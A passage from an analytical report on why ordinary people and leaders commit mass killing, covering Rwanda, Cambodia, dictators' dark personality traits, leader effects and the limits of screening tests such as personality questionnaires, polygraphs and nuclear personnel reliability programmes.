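Straus is sceptical of explanations that emphasise radio, and the men he interviewed mostly described being recruited in person. Their accounts are consistent with an effect of 10%, since the other 90% of participation would have other causes. Even if the station changed people's behaviour, it may not have changed their beliefs. A farmer might have come to believe from a broadcast that his Tutsi neighbour was dangerous, or just learned that the government wanted the neighbour dead and would punish nobody for killing him.

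### Learning to enjoy violence

Some people come to like killing. The psychologists Roland Weierstall, Thomas Elbert and their colleagues have interviewed former fighters in several countries and prisoners in Rwanda about appetitive aggression, their term for violence that people find exciting or satisfying in itself. Their questionnaire includes questions about whether fighting made a person feel powerful and whether he enjoyed making an opponent suffer.

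People who had committed more violence tended to score higher. Among the Rwandan prisoners, high scorers also tended to have milder symptoms of post-traumatic stress, perhaps because a man who enjoys an attack is less likely to remember it with horror. Weierstall and Elbert think that the capacity to enjoy violence is widespread, that ordinary morality restrains it and that war can release it. If so, enjoyment of cruelty depends partly on circumstances, and a man who enjoyed killing during the genocide might have had no taste for it beforehand.

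Luft's interviews include accounts of this sort of change. One man, Jean-Baptiste, was married to a Tutsi woman, and a crowd told him he had to kill a man to save her. He jumped back when he saw the blood. Later, he said, "we became naturally cruel" and no longer needed orders or fines. Luft concludes that seeing Tutsi as less than human was often more a result of killing them than a cause.

However, interviews after the genocide can't establish that committing violence made men enjoy it. Men who already enjoyed hurting people would probably have volunteered more often, committed more violence and scored high afterwards. The same correlation would appear if men started out horrified and grew to like violence. Prisoners' own accounts don't settle the matter, since it is easier to admit to becoming cruel than to having always been cruel. Getting used to violence is also different from enjoying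 it.

Better evidence would need a measure of people's attitudes before they joined, which hardly ever exists. Studies of children abducted by armed groups can partly make up for this, because the children didn't volunteer. If many of them come to enjoy violence, an earlier taste for it can't explain why they were in the group, though it could still influence which of them fought most or survived.

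Habituation also takes time, and many Rwandan perpetrators had little. In Tare, the killers almost exterminated the local Tutsi in three attacks over four days, so a man who joined one attack did not have weeks to change. An acquired taste for killing is a more plausible explanation for militiamen who killed day after day than for most of the 200,000 perpetrators.

### A comparison with Cambodia

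The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, relied much more on prisons and other institutions, where guards and interrogators tortured and killed suspected enemies of the regime. In *The Complexity of Evil*, Williams (2020) interviewed former members about why they took part. He considers them generally ordinary people, as Straus does the Rwandan prisoners he interviewed. Williams's cases include a man forced to kill, an interrogator searching for networks of enemies, and a child guard whom the regime later turned against.

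Williams divides the factors behind participation into motivations, facilitative factors and contextual conditions. Motivations move a person to act, and include fear of punishment, pressure from comrades, hatred of the victims and the hope of a reward. At least one motivation must be present, and any one can be enough. Facilitative factors make participation easier but don't cause it by themselves, and contextual conditions are the wider circumstances that make genocide possible. Williams uses these categories to explain actions rather than types of people, because the same person can harm one victim and rescue another.

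With this framework, researchers can compare a Cambodian guard with a Rwandan farmer without assuming that they killed for the same reason. But it fits almost any case, and if any motivation can be sufficient, they can't use it to predict which of two guards will be crueller. Williams also deliberately leaves out the leaders. "Ordinary" again describes people whose personalities nobody measured beforehand.

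### How mass participation and concentrated killing fit together

Many people can have taken part in the genocide even if a small minority did most of the killing. In Straus's illustration, 200,000 people took part and a tenth of them did three quarters of the killing. But the two claims have different implications for what could have reduced the number of deaths.

On these numbers, the 20,000 most active killers killed 374,000 people and the other 180,000 killed 126,000. Stopping the 20,000 would therefore have saved about three times as many lives as persuading all the others to refuse, assuming nobody took the place of the 20,000.

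That comparison treats the two groups as independent, but they were not. Civilians searched houses and fields and stood at roadblocks, which helped soldiers and militiamen find more victims than they probably would have on their own. Militiamen also threatened civilians who held back, and many civilians would have stayed home without the armed minority.

It matters even more whether other men would have killed as many people in their place. If the most active killers killed so many because they had guns and orders, the government could have armed other men instead, and removing particular soldiers would have saved few lives. If they killed so many because they were unusually eager, their replacements would have killed fewer. Comparing soldiers from the same unit who had the same weapons and orders would help settle this. If a few of them did most of the killing, that would be good evidence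 that personality mattered. The Rwandan figures don't permit this comparison, because they show how unevenly people killed but don't separate the effect of personality from that of weapons and orders.

About one in six adult men joined attacks on their neighbours. Only a few per cent of people score very high on dark traits, so even if all of them had joined, most participants would have come from the rest of the population.

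## How much depends on the personality of leaders

A small group of extremists decided that there would be a genocide in Rwanda, and hardly any of the 200,000 or so people who joined the attacks had a say in that decision. Similarly, if most of the policemen at Józefów had refused to shoot, the rest could still have killed all the victims. But if the men who ordered the murder of Europe's Jews had decided against it, the policemen's battalion would probably have spent that summer on ordinary police duties.

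The dispositional view is consistent with what historians have learned about ordinary killers. A few very unusual people could cause most of the world's cruelty while inflicting little of it themselves, if they give the orders and others obey, conform or join in for their own reasons.

### The case from Hitler, Stalin and Mao

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that dictators with strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin repeatedly turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their relatives to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. According to Albert Speer, his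 armaments minister, Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again. All three also spent enormous resources on their own personality cults.

This evidence varies in quality. Speer spent decades after the war distancing himself from Hitler, so he had a reason to make Hitler look monstrous. The story about Mao comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, whose use of sources many China specialists have criticised. The evidence against Stalin is stronger, because his signature survives on lists of people to be shot.

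Even if all the stories about a ruler's cruelty are true, that cruelty may not have caused most of the deaths under his rule. Hitler may have enjoyed watching a few conspirators die, but there is no record of him visiting a death camp, so enjoyment is an unlikely motive for the Holocaust. Most of the people who died in Mao's Great Leap Forward starved. A ruler can cause a famine without enjoying it, though caring little about who dies probably makes one more likely.

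Althaus and Baumann also chose their examples from among the worst outcomes. To show that dark traits matter, they would need to compare these men with leaders who had similar traits but did little harm, and with leaders who did great harm but lacked those traits. They acknowledge that nobody has made this comparison rigorously. They also warn that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who caused disasters and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good.

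By comparison, Althaus and Baumann think Juan Carlos of Spain, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, Mikhail Gorbachev and Kemal Atatürk, who all came to power in fairly autocratic systems, used that power more benignly. Atatürk is a doubtful example, since his army killed thousands of Kurds in Dersim in 1937 and 1938.

A useful comparison is between Stalin and Nikita Khrushchev, who took over the same party, police and ideology after Stalin died in 1953 and did much less harm. This suggests that the fate of the country depended on who led it. But Khrushchev had helped to carry out Stalin's terror in Moscow and Ukraine in the 1930s, so his own behaviour evidently depended a great deal on who was above him. The comparison is also imperfect because the worst of the terror had ended more than 14 years before Stalin died.

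### Whether it matters who leads

It is hard to measure a leader's influence because countries usually change leaders for reasons that also affect the results. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes, for example, that coups are less likely when the economy is growing and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. If growth improves under a new leader, the leader may have caused it or may just have taken office when a recovery was due.

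Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of these deaths has little to do with the state of the country. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they collected data on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. If leaders made no difference, growth should change no more after these deaths than at other times. Jones and Olken found that it changed more, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

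Individual leaders have a large effect on economic growth. *Leader Value Added* reports that, on Jones and Olken's estimates, the standard deviation of leaders' contributions to annual growth is about 1.5 percentage points. A leader one standard deviation above average who added 1.5 points every year for a decade would leave the economy about 16% larger than an average leader would.

This is good evidence that it matters who leads an autocracy, but it isn't direct evidence about killing. A ruler may well have more influence over killing than over growth, since he can order a massacre but can't order an economy to grow. The leaders' deaths also don't show why the change of leader mattered. A successor may be kinder than the man he replaces, or he may be more competent, hold different beliefs or depend on different allies. *Leader Value Added* emphasises that a finding about leaders in general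 is little help in judging what any particular leader contributed.

### Whether mass killing requires an unusual leader

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino agrees that leaders are decisive but thinks their reasons are usually strategic. In *Final Solutions*, he defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. His cases include killings by communist governments in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia, the genocides in Armenia, Nazi Germany and Rwanda, and wars against guerrillas in Guatemala and Afghanistan.

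Valentino finds that the impetus for mass killing usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, often without active support from the rest of society. Their cruelty is what this report calls instrumental, because they use mass killing to achieve their most important goals, counter threats to their power or solve problems they can't solve otherwise.

Suppose a general is losing to guerrillas who depend on villagers for food and shelter. He may conclude that the surest way to defeat them is to destroy the villages. He need not hate the villagers or enjoy their deaths, and a successor with the same army and the same enemy might reach the same conclusion. If so, removing the general would achieve little, even though he made the decision.

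Historians usually object that genocide often goes far beyond what any strategy requires. The Wilson Quarterly's review of the book, *Final Solutions*, points out that the Ottoman government deported Armenians into the Syrian desert to kill them, and that Hutu extremists let no Tutsi escape from Rwanda. If the aim had been only to remove a threat, expulsion might have been enough.

The Rwandan example is weaker than it seems, because the rebel army consisted largely of Tutsi refugees from earlier violence and their children. The extremists could have had a strategic reason, however monstrous, to let nobody leave. The reviewer's example of the death camps is stronger, because strategy may explain a government's methods without explaining its goals. The Nazis planned the camps methodically, but their goal of a Europe without Jews was not a sensible response to any real danger.

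Strategic reasons alone also seldom explain a massacre, since many governments have fought guerrillas without killing 50,000 civilians. Two rulers might see the same advantage in a massacre, and one might reject it because he could not bear to give the order. Callousness could therefore matter even when it is not the motive, because a callous ruler lacks an objection that would stop most people.

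Valentino recommends preventing mass killing by disarming and removing the leaders responsible. This would work best if their successors chose differently, which implies that leaders' goals or characters matter as well as the problems they face.

### What psychologists found at Nuremberg

In 1945, the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the Rorschach test to surviving Nazi leaders imprisoned at Nuremberg awaiting trial. In this test, people describe what they see in inkblots. They disagreed about the results. Kelley thought people like the defendants could be found in any country, while Gilbert saw serious abnormalities in several of them.

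Later interpretations of the Nuremberg defendants' Rorschach tests also disagreed. In 1975 Florence Miale and Michael Selzer concluded that most of the defendants were psychologically disturbed, but they knew whose answers they were reading. The following year Molly Harrower mixed some of the defendants' answters with those of other people, including clergymen and psychiatric patients, and asked Rorschach experts to examine them without names, but the experts could not pick out the Nazis. Researchers who rescored the answers in the 1990s with a more standardised method also found no single Nazi personality.

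The contrast between the two studies from the 1970s is good evidence that experts find abnormality more easily when they know what a person has done. It doesn't prove that the defendants were ordinary, because an inkblot test may be poor at detecting callousness, there were only about 20 men, and Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels were already dead.

### Rating leaders from a distance

Most leaders will not take a personality test, so researchers usually ask other people to rate them. *A scoping review of research literature* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of dark traits in politicians. Third parties provided some or all of the ratings in 80% of them, and only 17.5% involved the politicians themselves.

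*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compares the personalities of 14 leaders whom observers often describe as autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Viktor Orbán and Rodrigo Duterte, with those of 143 other candidates. The 157 candidates ran in 81 elections held between 2016 and 2019. More than 1,800 scholars rated them, an average of about six per candidate. Scores run from 0 to 4.

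| Trait | 14 autocratic leaders | 59 other right-wing candidates | All 143 other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The gap in psychopathy is bigger than Nai and Toros suggest. They report an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, but their formula assumes that the two groups are the same size. Correcting for the unequal sizes raises the gap to more than one standard deviation. However, the gap shrinks by nearly half when the comparison is only with other right-wing candidates, and the scholars who rated the candidates leaned slightly to the left on average. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the raters' politics, although right-wing candidates may also differ from left-wing ones in psychopathy.

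Another problem is that the scholars knew what the leaders had done. One of the questions was whether a candidate tended to be callous or insensitive. Duterte was fairly open about using extrajudicial killings in his war on drugs, so a scholar could rate him as callous on that basis alone. If researchers then use the rating to explain the killings, their explanation is circular. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. Nai and Toros didn't ask the scholars who was an autocrat, but this helps only partly, because the scholars read much the same news as the observers who call these leaders autocrats.

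The ratings may also measure a general impression more than eight separate traits. A single dimension accounted for more than half of the variation in the scores, with agreeable, calm and conscientious candidates at one end and narcissistic, psychopathic and Machiavellian ones at the other. This could be because dark traits tend to occur together, or because scholars gave better ratings to candidates they liked.

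Even accurate ratings of these leaders would be limited evidence about mass killers. All 14 reached power through elections, and Nai and Toros had no ratings of leaders from countries such as China and North Korea. Some leaders not associated with atrocities also had very high scores, including Emmanuel Macron, who scored above 3.5 for narcissism.

Evidence on closed dictatorships is even thinner. *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009) based its profile of North Korea's leader on a 225-item questionnaire that a single South Korean psychiatrist filled in about him. Kim scored 81.1 for sadistic personality disorder, compared with 81.0 for Saddam Hussein and 75.9 for Hitler in similar studies. Different people rated each man, so small differences mean little. But Hitler had the lowest score and was responsible for by far the most deaths, so the scores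 are a poor guide to how much harm a ruler does.

In *Nuclear psychopathy?*, Smith, Graña and colleagues (2025) had 149 experts rate 13 leaders involved in the Suez Crisis, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Yom Kippur War. The average ratings were highly reliable, and leaders from different political systems scored high on psychopathic traits. Averaging reduces individual errors, but experts who have read the same biographies could share the same errors and agree closely on a wrong rating.

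Smith and colleagues describe research by John Harden in which American presidents whom historians rated as more narcissistic were more likely to start conflicts with other countries without support from allies. The three highest scorers, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, started about half of these conflicts. But all three governed when the United States was already a great power, so they had more opportunities to do so than most earlier presidents, and the historians knew about their wars when rating them.

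Among American presidents, the psychopathic trait of fearless dominance, which includes boldness and charm, was associated with better handling of crises, while impulsive, antisocial tendencies were associated with attempts to impeach them. A single psychopathy score could therefore obscure which of these traits a president had.

### Whether power attracts cruel people or creates them

If rulers are more callous than other people, callous people may be better at getting power, or power may have made the rulers callous. Research on the first possibility mostly concerns less powerful leaders. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 studies of psychopathic tendencies and leadership. Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that people with such tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that there was no evidence that psychopaths filled every executive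 suite. The relationship between having these tendencies and becoming a leader was weak, but Landay and Harms conclude that organisations are failing to keep these people out, at least when they are men.

Another meta-analysis, *Narcissism and Leadership*, found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders but were no more effective in the role. Extraversion explained why they were more likely to become leaders. Groups may choose people for being confident and talkative, and some of those people are narcissistic.

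Even a weak correlation between psychopathy and the ability to gain power can have large effects among rulers. The table assumes that this ability follows a bell curve and that only one person in a million has enough of it to become a ruler. It shows how many rulers would score more than two standard deviations above the public's average for psychopathy. The last column also assumes that rulers above this threshold are ten times as likely as other rulers to order a mass killing.

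| Correlation between psychopathy and the ability to gain power | Rulers above the line | Share of mass killings they order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | About 20% |
| .10 | 6.5% | About 40% |
| .30 | 29% | About 80% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a relationship found among managers continues in a straight line up to heads of state. But the example illustrates how there could be a serious problem among rulers even if selection is weak in ordinary organisations. It also illustrates why the kind of competition matters. Althaus and Baumann argue that people who are reluctant to murder and betray are at a disadvantage where politics is unstable and there is no rule of law. So the correlation could be much higher in a revolutionary party that purges its members than in a company or a stable democracy.

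Althaus and Baumann accept that power also tends to corrupt. A ruler hears mostly praise, rarely meets his victims and has good reason to fear rivals, any of which could make him harsher. If these effects were the main cause of rulers' cruelty, rulers would start out much like other politicians and become crueller in office. Their cruelty should be visible before they had much power if the main cause were instead that cruel people are more likely to become rulers.

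Biographies can't easily settle the question, because a biographer who knows that someone became a tyrant will notice his childhood fights and broken friendships. Behaviour in office is ambiguous too. A man who had always wanted to hurt people but feared punishment would become more violent once nobody could punish him, even if his personality hadn't changed. A better test would be to measure the traits of many young politicians and then follow the whole group for decades, including those who never reach high office.

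If power mainly attracts callous people, keeping them out of power could prevent a lot of harm. If power mainly corrupts people, their replacements would become callous too, and limits on power would do more good. Jones and Olken found that leaders matter less where they face more constraints, which suggests that such limits can help in either case.

### Conviction as a rival explanation

A leader may order a massacre because he believes it is right. Althaus and Baumann concede that fanatical ideologies, such as fascism and violent forms of communism, have plausibly affected history much more than the personalities of individuals have. They study personality anyway, partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for stable government, while few work on the problem of malevolent leaders. This neglect is a reason to study the problem, but it doesn't make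 personality a more important cause.

Conviction can make killing feel like a duty. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told his generals that most of them knew what it was like to see a thousand corpses together, and that they had remained decent men. He wanted to strengthen their resolve, so the speech is not a reliable guide to his own feelings. But he praised them for enduring the killing, which suggests he did not think they enjoyed it.

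Personality and ideology are hard to separate because they influence each other. Althaus and Baumann cite surveys in which people with sadistic and psychopathic traits were more likely to endorse violence for ideological goals. They think dark traits lead to extreme beliefs more than the reverse, partly because personality changes less easily than belief. This is plausible, but the surveys don't show that most fanatics are callous. Few people have strong dark traits, so most members of a mass movement, as in Rwanda, must lack them.

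Leaders also change the ideologies they adopt. Stalin and Mao each developed Marxism in a more violent direction. Khrushchev broadly shared Stalin's beliefs but did much less harm, so ideology alone doesn't determine how many people a government kills. Yet communist governments carried out mass killings in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia under three different leaders. Their shared ideology may be to blame, but all three governments also came to power through revolution and civil war, which may favour ruthless leaders.

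A settled conviction is a disposition, so a ruler's beliefs are still a dispositional explanation for a massacre. But the ruler need not be a rare kind of person, since millions of people may share those beliefs. Hitler seems to have had both extreme convictions and strong dark traits, so his case can't show whether either alone would have been enough. A ruler who was gentle with his family, honest with his colleagues and sincerely convinced that a minority had to die could order the same killings and still score low on a test for dark traits.

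## What screening individuals could and could not change

Screening means testing or vetting people, for example for dark traits, to keep some of them out of a position. How much harm screening prevents depends on how many people would do harm in that position, how well it identifies them, and who replaces the people it excludes.

### What a perfect test would change

A simple model shows why the situation matters so much. Suppose people's dispositions to harm others follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and people act when their disposition exceeds a threshold set by the situation. Pressure to do harm lowers the threshold, so people with weaker dispositions act too.

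Milgram's obedience rates can be converted into thresholds of this kind. When participants chose the shocks themselves, 2.5% gave the maximum, which puts the threshold at 1.96 standard deviations, because 2.5% of a bell curve lies above that point. When the experimenter gave orders and the learner was in the next room, 62.5% gave the maximum, which puts the threshold at −0.32, slightly below average. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a perfect test first removed the 5% of people with the strongest disposition to harm.

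| Milgram's version | Gave every shock | Threshold | After removing the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 2.5% | 1.96 | 0% |
| Rebelling peers | 10% | 1.28 | 5.3% |
| Absent experimenter | 22.5% | 0.76 | 18.4% |
| Orders, learner in the next room | 62.5% | −0.32 | 60.5% |
| Another person presses the lever | 92.5% | −1.44 | 92.1% |

The test ends the harm when people choose freely, because it rejects everyone above the threshold, but it makes almost no difference when people are under orders. To halve the obedience rate of 62.5% by screening, the experimenter would have to reject about 45% of all applicants. Sending the experimenter out of the room reduced obedience by more than half without rejecting anybody.

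The free-choice figure is based on one man out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. In that case, the same test would leave more than 8% of people giving the maximum shock.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes a single disposition, when different traits seem to predict freely chosen harm and harm under orders. A test that removed the most callous 5% might leave obedience at 62.5%. A test for deference could reduce obedience, but it would miss the sadists. Few employers would want to use it, because they would be rejecting applicants who tend to follow instructions.

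The model also takes the situation as given, although people in charge create situations for everyone below them. Suppose screening rejects a commander who would order 100 subordinates to hurt prisoners, and his replacement lets them choose whether to do so. If they behave like Milgram's participants, the number who do severe harm falls from about 62 to two or three. Screening the subordinates perfectly but keeping the commander would still leave about 60 who do severe harm. Screening can therefore prevent far more harm when it applies to someone who sets the conditions for others, provided that his replacement doesn't give the same order.

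### What an imperfect test would change

No real test is perfect. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that the number of mistakes depends on the test's accuracy, the score that counts as a fail, and the base rate, which is the share of the population with the characteristic being tested for.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 80 of the 100 dangerous candidates and 495 of the 9,900 others. About 14% of the 575 people flagged are dangerous, and the test misses the other 20 dangerous candidates.

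The test is still useful because it lowers the chance that a group of ten includes at least one dangerous person from 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) to 2.1%. Only 0.21% of the 9,425 candidates who pass are dangerous. The table compares these results with those for a base rate of 10%, which might be more realistic for a position that attracts dangerous people.

| For 10,000 candidates | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
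|---|---|---|
| Dangerous candidates | 100 | 1,000 |
| Candidates the test flags | 575 | 1,250 |
| Dangerous people among those flagged | 80 (14%) | 800 (64%) |
| Dangerous people who pass | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that ten unscreened people include a dangerous one | 9.6% | 65% |
| Chance that ten people who passed include a dangerous one | 2.1% | 21% |

With the higher base rate, failing the test is much stronger evidence that a candidate is dangerous, but passing it is much less reassuring. The risk also grows with the number of people hired. Even with a base rate of 1%, an organisation that hires 100 people who passed has a 19% chance of including at least one dangerous person.

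These figures assume a very good test. If test scores and the disposition to harm both follow bell curves, and the dangerous people are the 1% with the strongest disposition, scores and disposition would have to correlate at about .80 for the test to perform this well. Personality measures seldom correlate nearly that strongly with behaviour. A test that correlates at .30 and flags 5% of candidates would catch only about 19 of the 100 dangerous people, and the risk for a group of ten would fall from 9.6% to 8.2%.

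The National Research Council made a similar calculation for polygraph tests, which record heart rate and other bodily changes while a person answers questions. It imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with an accuracy of 0.90 (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), which it considered better than could be expected of the polygraph. To catch eight of the spies, examiners would also flag 1,598 loyal employees, about 200 for each spy caught. If they required stronger evidence before flagging anyone, they would flag only 39 loyal employees but miss eight of the ten spies.

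With the stricter standard, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly. An examiner who passed everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly, so overall accuracy is almost meaningless when the people the test is meant to find are so rare.

A second test can reduce the false alarms. If the 575 people flagged in the first example took a different test with the same accuracy, it would flag 64 of the 80 dangerous people and about 25 of the 495 others. Most of the people flagged by both tests would be dangerous, but 36 of the original 100 dangerous people would have been missed. These figures assume that the tests make independent mistakes, but a man who can charm a psychologist may also charm his referees. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining methods, but found no serious research on whether it works.

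The right cutoff depends on the position. Wrongly rejecting one candidate in 20 matters little to an employer with hundreds of good applicants for a single powerful job, but much more to a police force that can't fill its vacancies. It always harms the person rejected.

### How well personality tests work in practice

Some of the best evidence on screening comes from police forces, which have tested recruits' personalities for decades. Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2004) combined published and unpublished studies and found a modest but statistically significant link between recruits' test results and their later job performance. The California Psychological Inventory, a questionnaire about normal personality, predicted performance better than the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists developed to detect mental disorders.

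A police officer can get good job ratings without treating people decently. *Predicting Postprobationary Job Performance of Police Officers*, by Roberts, Tarescavage and colleagues, compared applicants' scores on versions of these two tests with the ratings supervisors later gave them. But a supervisor may never hear about an officer who beats suspects, or may approve of him. Studies of misconduct itself have had mixed results. In some, MMPI scores predicted which officers would cause problems, but in others they were of little use.

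These studies probably underestimate how well the tests would work on all applicants, because they can only track the conduct of those who were hired. If scores correlated at .30 with later conduct among all applicants, and a force hired only the better-scoring half, the correlation among those hired would be about .19. But even .30 is far below the correlation required in the calculation for a good test.

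Another problem is that most tests of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews, and Althaus and Baumann point out that an intelligent person can lie in them. The preferred answer to a question about enjoying hurting people is easy to guess, and anyone can look up many of the questionnaires and their scoring rules. The research on dark traits relied mostly on anonymous volunteers who had little reason to lie, so its correlations may not hold when a job depends on the answers.

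Suppose that half of the dangerous people in the first example give false answers and pass, while the test still catches 80% of the others. It then catches 40 dangerous people and misses 60, and the risk for a group of ten falls only from 9.6% to about 6.2%. The people it misses will tend to be the ones who plan ahead and control what they say. Honest applicants may fail because they admit to ordinary selfishness.

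The most dangerous people may also be hard to find because they are patient. Althaus and Baumann point out that researchers mostly study callous people who are also impulsive, since these often end up in prison. Someone who is cruel but patient may never commit a crime or see a therapist, so a test based on diagnosed psychopaths could miss him. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on how many such people there are, because they rarely come to researchers' attention.

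### Asking people who know the candidate

Screeners can give questionnaires to a candidate's former colleagues, who have seen how he treats people. Althaus and Baumann consider such reports harder to manipulate than self-reports, but warn that a dangerous person may have charmed, bribed or deceived the people who know him. The more power he has, the less reliable reports from his subordinates become, since subordinates may fear he will find out who criticised him.

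They also doubt that people are good at recognising dangerous leaders. Winston Churchill once said that Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Harry Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. So experienced politicians can misjudge a man they meet, though Churchill and Truman needed Stalin's cooperation and had a motive to think well of him. People who worked under Stalin for years were in a better position to judge.

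People who know about a problem also don't always report it. In *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, a senior defence official said that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to potential problems with people who handled nuclear weapons. One serviceman carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and said he would have no problem killing anyone. His peers knew this, but his supervisors did not find out until he had killed three people and himself. Another talked about suicide before killing himself on guard duty, and his peers said they had not reported it because he was always joking.

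These cases suggest that investigators would learn more by questioning former colleagues than by waiting for someone to come forward. American investigators already talk to former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours when someone needs a top-secret clearance. Such a thorough search is expensive, and an enemy of the candidate can lie to the investigators.

### Tests that resist manipulation

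Althaus and Baumann propose developing "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, their term for strong dark traits. One possibility is to record a person's brain activity while they watch people or animals in pain, and look for signs of pleasure or a lack of distress. Such tests would be used to screen heads of government, chief executives and others with great influence, much as governments use security clearances.

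They argue that a trusted test would also give everyone the same information. Many people suspected Hitler, Stalin and Mao were dangerous, but they had no objective evidence, so supporters could dismiss the accusation as slander, and making it could be risky. If everyone had known that these men had failed a reliable test, the three might have found it much harder to gain power.

Stalin's history gives some reason to doubt that screening would keep malevolent people out of power. In 1923 Lenin recommended in a letter that the party remove Stalin as general secretary because he was too rude, and the party's leaders read it and kept him. A letter from a dying leader is not an objective test, but Stalin's colleagues kept him partly because he was useful against their rivals, and a test result would not have made him less useful. Althaus and Baumann concede that some voters may even want a somewhat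 malevolent leader.

The tests could be valuable even if they are imperfect and not widely used. Only a few thousand people may hold positions in which extreme callousness could cause a catastrophe, so a test that costs thousands of dollars per person could be worthwhile. Candidates could also find it harder to cheat on several tests with different weaknesses than on any one of them. Althaus and Baumann add that screening would help even if only a few companies or government departments used it, and that candidates for powerful positions have a reason to volunteer if taking the tests makes others trust them.

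However, the technical obstacles are serious. In Caspar's small free-choice experiment, brain recordings correlated at about .50 with the shocks people ordered. If a brain test correlated that strongly with dangerousness and flagged 5% of 10,000 candidates, it would catch only about 36 of the 100 most dangerous. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that neuroscience studies are often too small to give repeatable results.

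People may be able to cheat even on tests that measure the body instead of asking questions. The National Research Council found that people can deliberately change every bodily response a polygraph measures, for example by controlling their thoughts. A candidate in a brain scanner might likewise think about something else when he sees a picture of an injured child. Measures that are harder to fake also tend to be less precise.

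People disagree about how neglected the problem is. Althaus and Baumann suggest that few people have worked on such tests because they are expensive, because callous people can be useful to their employers, and because most people overestimate how well they judge character. But psychologists have worked for decades on questionnaires that are harder to fake. Their slow progress is a reason to expect small improvements rather than a reliable detector, although brain-based screening tests have received much less attention.

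### What the nuclear programmes show

The United States has screened people who work with nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. In 1990 its Personnel Reliability Program covered about 66,500 people. Candidates must pass a security investigation, a medical check with a psychological evaluation if necessary, and an interview with the official who certifies them. Their superiors keep monitoring them after that, and members can take themselves off duty if they are ill or under stress.

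According to GAO, the programme permanently removed less than 4% of its members each year, for reasons such as drug use, negligence, serious crimes and poor health. Most of the current grounds for mandatory removal concern alcohol or drugs (ClearanceJobs, 2025). The others are losing a security clearance and losing the certifying official's confidence. Callousness and cruelty are not listed, though an official could lose confidence in someone for either. The programme therefore mainly tests whether people are sober, stable and dependable.

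Nobody knows how much harm this screening has prevented. No American has detonated a nuclear weapon without authorisation, but the weapons also have locks and codes, and the military doesn't allow anyone to be alone with them. Deliberate misuse would probably be extremely rare even without screening, so a perfect record is weak evidence that screening works. The three murders are equally weak evidence that it doesn't, because nobody knows how many similar crimes would have happened without it.

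The evidence about how officials have applied the rules is better. In 1992 GAO found that the criteria gave little guidance on how recent or serious behaviour had to be to disqualify someone. At one site, six of the 54 people whose files it checked had used drugs before joining, and the files contained no explanation of why officials had certified them anyway. GAO's later review, *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, reports that commanders without nuclear experience often applied the standards too strictly or too loosely.

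That review also reports that the Air Force reconsidered 3,167 security guards whom the programme had rejected or removed, and in early 2016 found that 2,628 of them (83%) could qualify. The original decisions were not necessarily all mistakes, because some guards had since recovered from medical problems and the military had dropped some grounds for exclusion, including one relating to hypnosis. The Air Force was also short of qualified guards at the time, which gave it an incentive to be lenient, and it had not yet studied how well its new standards worked.

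Inspections of a screening programme can take the place of the screening itself. Reviews in 2014 found that frequent inspections focused so heavily on paperwork that units ran their reliability programmes to pass the inspections. One person's mistake could lead to a failing grade for a whole submarine or air wing. According to the GAO review, the military responded by replacing some paperwork checks with questions about what officials knew and how they would handle particular cases.

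The US Department of Energy has a similar programme for people with access to certain nuclear materials and facilities. The department's *What Is the HRP?* describes reviews by supervisors, doctors, managers and security specialists, with a psychological test every three years. A 2006 inspection by the department's Office of Inspector General found weaknesses at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in the medical and supervisory evaluations and in how officials selected people for drug and alcohol tests.

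The Department of Energy also used polygraphs, even though the National Research Council had concluded that they were too inaccurate to rely on for screening the department's employees. Congress told the department to revise its polygraph programme in light of the council's report. Several years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding polygraph screening to abolishing it.

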